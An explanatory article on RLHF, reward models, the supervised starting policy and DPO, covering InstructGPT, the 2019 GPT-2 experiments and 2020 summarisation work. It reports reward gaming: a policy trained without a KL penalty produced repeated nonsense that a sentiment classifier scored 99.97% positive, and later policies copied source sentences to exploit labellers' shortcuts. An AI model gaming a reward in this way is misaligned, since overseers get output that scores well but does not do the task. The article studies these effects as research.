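# Reward models, direct preference optimisation and the supervised starting policy: how the stages of preference training depend on each other

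## Base models, example answers and comparisons: the three-stage method

In preference training, people compare two or more of a language model's responses to the same prompt and mark the best one. Developers then use these judgements to train the model further, making responses like the chosen ones more probable. The two main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF uses the judgements to train a second network, the reward model, to score responses. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score more highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the judgements. Developers usually apply either method after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts paired with good responses.

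Whether a developer can skip the supervised stage depends on what the supervised model is for, and in RLHF it has several uses. InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3, is a good example because its three-stage pipeline was the standard form of RLHF for several years. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the size of each dataset, each network's starting weights, and the effects of replacing some of those weights.

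### How a base model treats an instruction

A base model, such as GPT-3, has been trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Given a prompt, it produces text that could plausibly come next, and that text is often not an answer.

One prompt from InstructGPT's training data defines "serendipity" and ends with the instruction "Use the word in a sentence." A labeller, one of about 40 contractors OpenAI hired to write and judge text, answered with a sentence about running into Margaret and meeting Tom. GPT-3 continued the prompt as if it were a vocabulary worksheet, writing three new definitions of serendipity, each followed by the same instruction, but no example sentence. The InstructGPT model of the same size restated the definition and added an example about a woman called Lori, who moved to a city and came upon the right job. Ouyang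 and colleagues chose this prompt and four others from a set of fifteen to show a range of tasks, but they did not select among the outputs.

GPT-3's continuation is reasonable given its training, because pages that contain one exercise often contain another. A language model can be thought of as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Under GPT-3's policy, a sentence about a lucky meeting has some probability, and another worksheet item presumably has much more. Fine-tuning shifts probability from the worksheet item to the sentence.

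GPT-3's responses improved a lot when researchers put a carefully chosen set of examples before the instruction, which suggests that it could already do much of what people asked of it. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the examples 71% of the time. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Its reason is that the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes a similar view of light fine-tuning, but doubts that this view will hold for the most advanced models, whose developers now spend far more compute after pretraining.

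### Stage one: supervised fine-tuning

Each of InstructGPT's three stages had its own set of prompts.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labellers | Sent by customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

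Labellers had to write most of the prompts for the supervised stage because customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3. Once OpenAI had an early supervised model that accepted instructions, customers tried it, and their prompts made up most of the other two datasets.

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example responses. Write x for the prompt and y for the example response, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

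L(SFT) = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the policy, and π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) is the probability it gives to token t of the example, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Σₜ is the sum over all the tokens in the response. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the loss is small only if the policy gives every token of the example a high probability. Pretraining uses the same calculation, but Lambert explains that when developers train on examples, they leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce responses and not to predict what users will type.

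Training with this loss on the sentence about Margaret makes that sentence more probable. Other responses become less probable only because the probabilities must add up to one. The loss doesn't compare responses, and nothing in the data marks another worksheet item as a worse response than a dull but correct sentence.

The loss is also an imperfect guide to quality. In the InstructGPT work, the loss on held-out examples stopped improving after the first pass over the training examples, but the researchers trained for 16 passes because human ratings kept rising. They chose their final SFT models by the scores a reward model gave to the responses, so even in the textbook pipeline, the outcome of stage one depended partly on stage two.

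### Stage two: the reward model

For the second stage, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair forms a comparison, which consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a less preferred one.

The reward model is itself a language model with its last layer replaced. In place of a probability for every possible next token, it gives one number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a complete response. To connect these numbers to people's choices, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how the chance of a preference depends on the difference between two scores:

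P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The subscripts w and l stand for the winning and the losing response, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. The loss for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

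L(reward) = − log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

If the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred response one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order. Ouyang and colleagues processed all the pairs from one ranking together and averaged the loss over them. When they shuffled the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in several pairs.

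The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every score would leave it unchanged. The researchers therefore set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own example responses averaged zero.

People sometimes disagree about which response is better, and this limits a reward model's measured accuracy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. These are good results, but they apply to the kind of responses the labellers had been ranking.

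### Stage three: reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The third stage needs prompts but no further human judgements. The policy produces a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) slightly changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. InstructGPT's policies went through 256,000 of these rounds, about eight per prompt, generating a new response each time.

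Reward alone would be a poor target. The reward model is an approximation, and a policy that does nothing but raise its score can end up with responses that score well and read badly. So the objective has a second term, which Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, writes in this form:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

E[ r(x, y) ] is the expected reward, the average score of the responses that the policy π produces to the training prompts. π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen model whose weights never change during this stage. KL( π ‖ π_ref ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. For a given prompt it is the average, over responses y drawn from π, of

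log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. InstructGPT used 0.02. At that setting, the penalty reduces the reward by about 0.14 points for a response that is a thousand times more probable under the trained policy than under the reference policy. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.14 points means a predicted preference of only 53%, so the penalty allows very large changes in probability for quite small gains. The penalty still matters, as Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were best with β at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

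The penalty also makes the result depend on what the reference policy can already do. As the reference policy's probability for a response approaches zero, the logarithm in the formula grows without limit, and so does the penalty for producing that response regularly. PPO has a related limit, because it can reinforce only the responses that the current policy produces. For example, the reward model almost never scores a sentence containing "serendipity" if the policy rarely writes one.

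Reinforcement learning made the InstructGPT models worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension. For most of the models, the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the third stage, which recovered much of the lost performance.

This recipe has been superseded, although its parts are still in use. DPO, which needs no separate reward model, spread through openly released models from late 2023. Rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, came into use soon afterwards. The amounts of data have also changed. By Lambert's account, Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, used about a million supervised examples and a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. For several of the large 2026 models, developers train separate copies of a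 shared supervised model in different skills, then distil these specialists into a single model. These recipes also begin with supervised fine-tuning.

### Four uses of the SFT model

In the standard account of RLHF, the SFT model enters the later stages in four places:

- It produces most of the responses that people compare.
- It supplies the reward model's initial weights.
- It is the starting policy, the model from which reinforcement learning begins.
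- It is the reference policy in the KL penalty.

A developer can change any one of these four dependencies without changing the others. This is easy to miss because diagrams of the method show a single box marked "SFT" with arrows leading out of it. InstructGPT used more than one set of weights for the four purposes.

In the main text, Ouyang and colleagues describe the reward model as starting from the SFT model, but in the appendix they say the final version started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that they had fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". They report similar results when they started from GPT-3 or from the SFT model. They give no figures, so it is hard to know how similar the results were, or on what measure.

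*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) found a large difference between reward models trained on the same comparisons but from different versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs in which one response is known to be better, the reward model trained from the base model scored 72.9, and the one trained from Tülu 3's SFT model scored 84.2. Tülu 3's later checkpoints, after DPO and after training with checkable rewards, gave 81.6 and 80.2. The gain from SFT came mostly from safety questions and deliberately difficult chat comparisons. Almost none came from ordinary chat, where the reward model trained from the base model already scored 93.9.

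The two findings may be compatible. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found only a loose connection between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and its usefulness in reinforcement learning. Once a reward model was reasonably good, a higher benchmark score brought hardly any improvement in the policy that PPO produced. However, performance fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, for instance when a reward model built on Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama trained a policy that began from Tülu 3's SFT model. The InstructGPT researchers mention only starting points that were versions of GPT-3, so their test would not have revealed a problem of that kind.

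InstructGPT's PPO training started from a separate SFT model, trained with two passes over the example responses instead of the standard model's 16 and with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The researchers tried one and two passes, with no pretraining text, 10% or 50%. The 10% mixture did best, but the choice made little difference overall. All of these variants had supervised training, so the experiment doesn't show how PPO would have performed starting from plain GPT-3.

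Other work has skipped supervised fine-tuning altogether, and whether this helps seems to depend on the model. Instead of a reward model, *BLEUBERI* (2025) used a reward that measures how much a response's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helped Llama-3.1-8B but harmed models from Alibaba's Qwen family, which did better with reinforcement learning straight from the base model. The starting policy also affects which reward model works best. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) trained several supervised starting policies against four public reward models, and the reward model that led to the best outcome differed from one policy to another.

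The reference policy is usually a frozen copy of the starting policy, as it was by default in InstructGPT, but the two can be different models. Ouyang and colleagues also ran the third stage with GPT-3 as the reference while the policy still started from a supervised model, to test whether a stronger penalty for moving away from GPT-3 would restore the lost reading-comprehension scores. It did not, even with β at 2, a hundred times the usual value, and they report that the choice of reference made little difference to this result. The experiment used a model with only 1.3 billion parameters, and it does not show whether people would have liked the responses equally well with either reference.

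Most of the responses that people compared for InstructGPT came from supervised policies, and some came from policies already trained with PPO. The source matters because of distribution shift, a difference between the responses a reward model was trained on and those it later has to score. Reinforcement learning creates this shift because it is meant to change what the policy produces. A reward model that predicts 72% of choices among the SFT model's responses may do much worse on those of a policy whose outputs have changed a lot. One remedy is to collect new comparisons from the latest policy and train a new reward model on them. The InstructGPT paper notes that stages two and three can alternate in this way.

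*RewardBench 2* also reports a marked drop in performance when PPO used a different collection of prompts from the one used to train the reward model. The compared responses need not come from a supervised model. In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained a reward model on the outputs of GPT-2 with no supervised stage beforehand.

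## GPT-2 in 2019: a reward model trained on an untuned model's outputs

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues ran that GPT-2 experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which Lambert treats as the start of RLHF on language models. They varied two things that later projects mostly held fixed. They trained some reward models only on the initial model's responses, and others also on the policy's responses as it changed. They usually started reinforcement learning from a base model, but in one set of runs they started from a model fine-tuned with supervised learning.

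### Four tasks and one method

The model was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Two of the tasks were about style. The researchers gave the model 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a large collection of books that is mostly fiction, and it wrote the next 24. In one task labellers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation, and in the other they picked the most "vividly descriptive" one.

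The remaining two tasks were to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which pairs each post with its author's own short summary, and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The researchers put "TL;DR:" after the text instead of giving GPT-2 an instruction, because on the web those letters usually come before a summary. They then let the model continue for up to 75 tokens.

Labellers working through the company Scale AI saw four responses at a time and chose the best. The reward model's loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two responses to four:

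L(reward) = − log [ e^r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ e^r(x, yᵢ) ]

Here y_b is the response the labeller chose, and Σᵢ is the sum over all four responses. If the four scores are equal, the reward model gives each response a 25% chance of being the favourite. A response that scores one point higher than each of the other three has a 48% chance.

PPO then trained the policy on two million generated responses, with a KL penalty for moving away from the initial model. In the main summarisation runs, plain GPT-2 served all four purposes that the SFT model serves in the standard account. The researchers changed GPT-2 only by lowering its sampling temperature, which makes probable tokens more probable.

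The reference policy mattered a great deal on the style tasks because labellers judged only mood or detail. The researchers relied on the penalty for departing from that policy to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they trained a policy without the penalty, using an automatic sentiment classifier in place of people, it produced text like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated its output 99.97% positive.

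### Style: offline labels were enough

In the offline runs, labellers compared only responses from the initial model. The researchers trained the reward model once and left it unchanged while PPO ran. To limit distribution shift in the online runs, labellers also compared new responses from the current policy during PPO, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels so far.

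Collecting labels online brought no gain on the style tasks. The researchers tested each pair of policies on 1,024 excerpts, with three labellers judging each excerpt. The policy trained on 5,000 offline labels beat the initial model 88% of the time on sentiment and 86% on descriptiveness. It won 50% of the time on sentiment and 48% on descriptiveness against a policy trained on 5,000 online labels, and 48% and 47% against one trained on 20,000 offline labels.

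These policies had moved far from the initial model, so there was a substantial shift for online labels to correct. The researchers adjusted β until the KL divergence reached 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. At 10 nats, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the trained policy as under the initial model.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that offline labels may have been enough because models need very little data to learn style. Earlier work had found that models trained on raw text can learn to classify sentiment from a handful of labels. A reward model that learns to recognise cheerfulness so easily can presumably also recognise it in text unlike its training examples.

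Another possible reason is how they prepared the model. Only the summarisation runs used an untuned model. For the style tasks, they had already fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus, the source of the prompts, before collecting any comparisons. That data was continuous text, with no separate prompts and answers, but when the task is to continue a novel, the next lines of a novel are example answers. This was therefore effectively supervised fine-tuning. Labellers were choosing among passages that already read like fiction, and the policy only had to change the mood.

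The data explanation has some direct support, because performance was about the same with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels and got worse only below 5,000. Nobody tested the other explanation, which would have required a style run starting from plain GPT-2. Ease of learning is probably a large part of the answer. Even so, the style result is not evidence that a reward model can do well after learning only from an untuned model's outputs, because none of these reward models was trained that way.

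Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduced the learning curves on the style tasks almost exactly, although the engineers had to substitute similar text for some of the original data, which had been lost. OpenAI's released code covers only offline collection and only a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, so it cannot be used to check the online summarisation runs.

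### Summaries: online labels did better, by an uncertain margin

For summarisation, the researchers trained one policy with 60,000 online labels and another with 60,000 offline labels. On TL;DR, labellers preferred the online policy 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% of the time according to its table of human evaluations. The paper does not explain the difference. On the news articles, labellers preferred the online policy 65% of the time. The researchers read the offline policy's summaries and often found them inaccurate, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says that the offline strategy "performed poorly".

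The size of this advantage is hard to trust because each figure compares only two training runs. The researchers also used ROUGE, an automatic score for how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written reference summary. Averaged over three versions of the score, the online policy got 28.7 on news and the offline policy got 25.6. Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap may be largely noise, since runs varied considerably and repeating them with human labellers was expensive. On TL;DR, the two policies' scores differed by only 0.1.

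In the human evaluations on TL;DR, an online policy trained on 30,000 labels beat the one trained on 60,000 by 60% to 40%. Doubling the labels should not make a policy worse, so chance differences between runs can apparently shift a result by ten points from an even split. The online policy's 64% is only 14 points from even. Its lead is probably real, because it appeared on both datasets and agrees with what the researchers saw when they read the summaries, but it could be much smaller or larger than reported.

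Rushed labelling does not seem to be the cause, because Scale collected the offline labels with the same fast turnaround as the online ones. If anything, the online labels were harder to check. Scale tested its freelancers by mixing in questions whose answers trusted labellers had agreed on. The initial model had written the responses in those questions, so as the policy changed, the test questions began to look different from the real ones.

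The untuned model's summaries seem to have been poor material for training a reward model. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, and only 6 of each 30 were free of unsupported statements. If each of the four summaries in a comparison has a one-in-five chance of being accurate, and the chances are independent, about 41% of comparisons contain no accurate summary, and the labeller can only pick the least bad. The independence assumption is crude, because some posts are harder to summarise than others, but the problem must have been common.

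A supervised model might not have fixed this. On news, GPT-2 fine-tuned on the human-written summaries was accurate in 19 of 30 cases, so by the same calculation about 2% of comparisons would contain no accurate summary. On TL;DR it was accurate in only 8 of 30, which gives 29%. An offline run from the supervised model would settle the question, but the paper reports none.

### Policies that copied

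Ziegler and colleagues call the online policies trained from plain GPT-2 "smart copiers". One post in the TL;DR data is by a musician who loves the singer Emma Blackery's songs, doesn't know why they are so moving, and is jealous of her ability. The poster's own summary was "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The online policy copied several sentences from near the start of the post. The supervised model wrote "I'm jealous of Emma Blackery's music and I have no clue why", which merges two separate remarks.

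The copying figures are 100 minus the percentage of sentences in each model's summaries that do not appear in the source, as given in OpenAI's account of the work. The accuracy figures come from the researchers' own judgements.

| Summaries written by | Copied sentences, TL;DR | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 3.7% | 8.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
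| Supervised GPT-2 | 3.1% | 16.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Plain GPT-2, then online RLHF | 71.0% | 97.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised GPT-2, then RLHF | 6.0% | 30.4% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| People (reference summaries) | 1.1% | 3.3% | not checked | not checked |

On TL;DR, the online policy began 28% of its summaries by copying the first three words of the post, but this fell to 0.2% when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". Plain GPT-2 also skipped greetings, so the policy may not have learned this from the reward model.

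Labellers preferred the copying policy to the one trained from the supervised model by 80% to 20% on TL;DR and 74% to 26% on news. They also preferred it to the human-written reference summaries, by 96% to 4% on TL;DR and 84% to 16% on news, which the researchers found worrying.

### The labellers' part in the copying

The clearest evidence about the labellers comes from comparing human-written summaries with lead-3, a simple baseline that copies the first three sentences of the text and uses no trained model. The labellers preferred lead-3 97% of the time on TL;DR and 89% on news. They even slightly preferred it to the copying policy. So these labellers favoured copied text regardless of the starting policy.

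The instructions told labellers to mark down inaccurate summaries and did not mention copying. A copied sentence is nearly always accurate, and it takes only a moment to see that it is copied. OpenAI describes the likely shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it". The researchers disagreed with these choices, as they found the reference summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. According to the paper's appendix, an author and a labeller picked the same TL;DR summary out of four only 38% of the time, while two authors agreed 61% of the time and random choice would give 25%. (The main text gives 46% for authors and labellers.)

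Later work suggests that shortcuts explain the preference on Reddit posts better than the one on news. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their labellers much more thoroughly. These labellers still rated lead-3 above the reference summaries on news, at 6.23 against 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Much of that gap came from length. The researchers also examined the 20 cases, out of 143, with the largest margins in favour of lead-3, and found the labellers' explanations reasonable. Thirteen of these 20 reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information not in the article. The reference summaries are highlights that news sites write for readers who have already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out.

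On TL;DR, however, simple copying did poorly with the new labellers. The 97% from 2019 therefore seems to have resulted from how the 2019 labellers worked, although the 2020 team had also removed many of the worst reference summaries. Their filter dropped summaries under 24 tokens, which would have removed the one about Emma Blackery.

### The starting policy's part

The labellers' preferences cannot fully explain the copying, because the run that started from the supervised model used the same labelling service and the same number of labels. That run ended with 6% of sentences copied on TL;DR, against 71% for the run that started from the base model. The gap on news was 67 points. There was only one run of each kind, but chance is unlikely to have produced such large gaps on both datasets.

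It is less clear why the supervised start made such a difference. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that plain GPT-2 sometimes copied, and that training reinforced the copies because they were accurate. This is surely part of what happened, but the supervised model gave PPO at least roughly as many copies to reinforce. Before reinforcement learning, it copied whole sentences almost as often as plain GPT-2 on TL;DR and twice as often on news.

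Counting only whole copied sentences may hide a difference between untuned and supervised models. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of each summary's word pairs that also appear, in the same order, in the post. On TL;DR, the share was between 61% and 76% for untuned models and about 49% for supervised ones. Those models were larger than GPT-2, and the untuned ones had example summaries in their prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive. If GPT-2 was similar, the untuned model was already reusing long stretches of the post, and training had to change it less than a supervised model to make it copy entire sentences.

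The KL penalty may also have contributed. When training began from the supervised model, that model was presumably the reference policy too. A summary consisting only of copied sentences may have been much less probable under it than under plain GPT-2, and so more heavily penalised. On news, the supervised model's paraphrases may also have been accurate often enough that copying offered less of an advantage. This doesn't explain the TL;DR results, where the supervised model's accuracy was barely better than plain GPT-2's.

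The 80% to 20% result doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning harms RLHF, because the judges were the same people whose preference for copying had shaped the winning policy. ROUGE scores rank the two policies the other way on both datasets, with the supervised start ahead by 12.5 to 11.2 on TL;DR. But ROUGE is biased too, because it rewards resemblance to reference summaries and the supervised model had trained on that kind of summary. The researchers' own accuracy check avoids both biases. They found 26 of 30 summaries accurate for the copying policy and 11 of 30 for the policy with the supervised start. So at this model size, the supervised start made summaries less accurate. It kept the policy paraphrasing, and GPT-2 paraphrased badly, often swapping names or joining unrelated facts. However, an accurate summary can still leave out the point of the post.

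### Stiennon and colleagues change the method

Ziegler and colleagues thought the quality of their data was the main limit, and that online collection had lowered that quality. New responses had to reach labellers and come back in about half an hour, which left little time to catch poor work. They proposed collecting labels in large batches instead. Several of them worked on the 2020 project, which did this and also started from a supervised model. That model replaced the untuned one in all four of its uses.

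In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending out batches of comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far, and later batches included responses from newer policies. They call this collection method "offline", but in the 2019 paper that word meant using only labels on the initial model's responses, so "batched" is a better name.

The researchers also worked much more closely with their labellers. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* describes about 80 contractors, paid by the hour, who were onboarded, could ask questions in a shared chat room, and had one-on-one video calls with the researchers. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of a subset of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. These figures are for choices between two summaries, where guessing would give 50%, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2019 ones.

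The results were far better. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy reached 70%, or about 65% after correcting for its longer summaries. This time, the policies did not end up mostly copying the post. By the word-pair measure, their overlap with it was 53% and 46%, close to the supervised models' 49%.

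It is tempting to credit the supervised start for all this, but too much else had changed.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Starting policy | Plain GPT-2 in the main runs | Supervised model |
| Collection | Online, with one offline run per dataset | Batched |
| Summaries in each comparison | Four, all written by models | Two, often including a human-written one |
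| Labellers | Freelancers working at speed | Contractors in regular contact with the researchers |
| Length of summaries | 55 to 75 tokens | Up to 48 tokens |
| PPO's value network | Shared with the policy | Separate |

Some of the less obvious changes could matter a lot. According to the paper's list of training data, about 44% of the comparisons behind the final reward model included a human-written summary, and just under a quarter included one from a policy already trained with PPO. None included a summary from an untuned model. This reward model was therefore trained on a much wider range of good and bad summaries than the 2019 offline reward models, and only some of those summaries came from the supervised model.

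The researchers did test a few of the changes separately. PPO uses a value network to estimate how much reward a partly written response will eventually earn, and giving this network its own weights clearly raised the reward that policies reached. They also found that doubling a reward model's size added about 1.8 percentage points to its accuracy, and doubling its training data added about 1.1. If that rate holds down to GPT-2's size, the move from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters alone would add five or six points.

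Every reinforcement learning policy listed in the 2020 paper began from a supervised model, so there is no run that combines the new labellers and larger models with an untuned starting policy. If such a run had copied as heavily as in 2019, the starting policy would look decisive; if not, better labels or larger models would more likely explain the drop in copying. The one direct comparison is still the 2019 run from supervised GPT-2, which copied little even with the old labellers. That suggests the supervised start was enough to prevent most of the copying, but it does little to explain why the 2020 summaries were so much better overall.

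In *on learning to summarize*, a 2020 post, the blogger nostalgebraist asks which parts of the method were necessary. He also notes that the people who judged the final policies seem to have supplied the training labels too, so a policy tuned to their preferences had an advantage over supervised models that had not been trained on them. One commenter guesses that the improvement over 2019 came mainly from better labels and larger models. This guess is plausible, but work on the same dataset has tended to keep the supervised start. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the 2020 results with the three stages in the usual order, and the TL;DR experiments in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also begin from a model fine-tuned on the Reddit summaries.

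## Direct preference optimisation in 2023: no reward model, but still a reference policy

In the 2019 and 2020 projects, people's comparisons reached the policy only through a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed that developers can do without the reward model. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, developers can train the policy itself with a loss very like the one for a reward model, without reinforcement learning. DPO still needs a reference policy, and in all three tasks they tried, that reference was a fine-tuned model. The mathematics doesn't require a fine-tuned reference, but they used one because of where the comparisons came from.

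### From the RLHF objective to a loss on comparisons

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective. For one prompt x, the best policy π is the one that maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

The second term is the KL penalty written out. Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise. Because r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), the two terms then fit into a single logarithm:

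E[ log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

The expression under π(y | x) would be a probability distribution over responses if it added up to one. Call its sum Z(x), and divide by it:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL( π ‖ π* ) − log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is π*, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled.

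Suppose there are only three possible responses and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × e^reward | Best policy | Log of best policy ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to 2.79, which is Z(x). Each value in the last column is the original reward minus 1.03, the logarithm of Z(x).

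Researchers knew the formula for π* before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^225 responses of 48 tokens, the length limit in the 2020 summarisation work. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

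Z(x) is still there. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. The final step is to put the policy in training in place of π* and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeller's actual choice:

L(DPO) = − log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

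This is InstructGPT's reward-model loss with the implicit reward, β log( π / π_ref ), in place of r. The implicit reward is positive for responses that training has made more probable than they were under the reference policy, and negative for those it has made less probable.

When training begins, the policy and the reference policy are normally identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is 0.69 on every comparison. β determines how far the probabilities must move to produce a given difference in implicit reward. For the preferred response to lead by one point, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 73%, its odds against the other response must grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, when β is 0.1, the default in the 2023 experiments. When β is 0.5, the value used for Reddit summaries, the factor is about 7.

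### How each comparison changes the policy

The gradient of the loss, which tells the training algorithm how to change the weights, is

−β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · ( ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) )

Here r̂ is the implicit reward. Training moves against the gradient, so the last bracket pushes the preferred response's probability up and the other's down. The σ term sets the size of the push. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.88 for a pair that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order by two points, and 0.12 for a pair in the right order by two points. Training therefore concentrates on comparisons that the policy still gets wrong. (The derivation in the paper's appendix has this term the wrong way round, which would give most weight to the pairs already in order. The version in the main text is correct.)

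The reference policy appears in the gradient only inside this weight, because its own probabilities never change. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler loss without the weight, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. When summarising Reddit posts, the resulting policy wrote things like "girl when when when" and kept repeating "when" for the rest of the summary. They attribute this to the loss lowering the rejected response's probability without limit. A log-probability has no lower bound, and without the weight, the loss keeps pushing it down even after the policy has learned the preference. The test removes the weight and the reference policy together, so it can't separate their effects.

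DPO doesn't guarantee that the preferred response becomes more probable. Its loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, and that difference also grows when both responses become less probable but the rejected one's probability falls further. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) cites several studies that observed or analysed this effect.

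### What DPO changes and what it keeps

| | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | Reward model, then policy and value network | Policy |
| Text generated during training | New responses in every round | None |
| Models in memory | Policy, value network, reward model, reference policy | Policy, reference policy |
| Prompts without comparisons | Usable in the third stage | Not usable |
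| Scoring a new response | Reward model alone | Policy and reference policy together |
| Objective | Expected reward minus β times KL divergence | Same |
| Assumption about preferences | Bradley–Terry | Same |
| Reference policy | Needed | Needed |

Much of DPO's appeal is that it needs fewer computing resources. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), PPO needs about 40 bytes of memory per parameter and DPO about 20, or 280 and 140 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Most of the saving comes from leaving out PPO's value network, because a network in training takes 18 bytes per parameter and a frozen one only 2. These estimates assume that all four of PPO's networks are the same size. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model 6 billion, so the saving there would have been proportionally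 smaller. With DPO, a developer can save more memory by computing the reference policy's probabilities for the whole dataset in advance and then unloading that policy.

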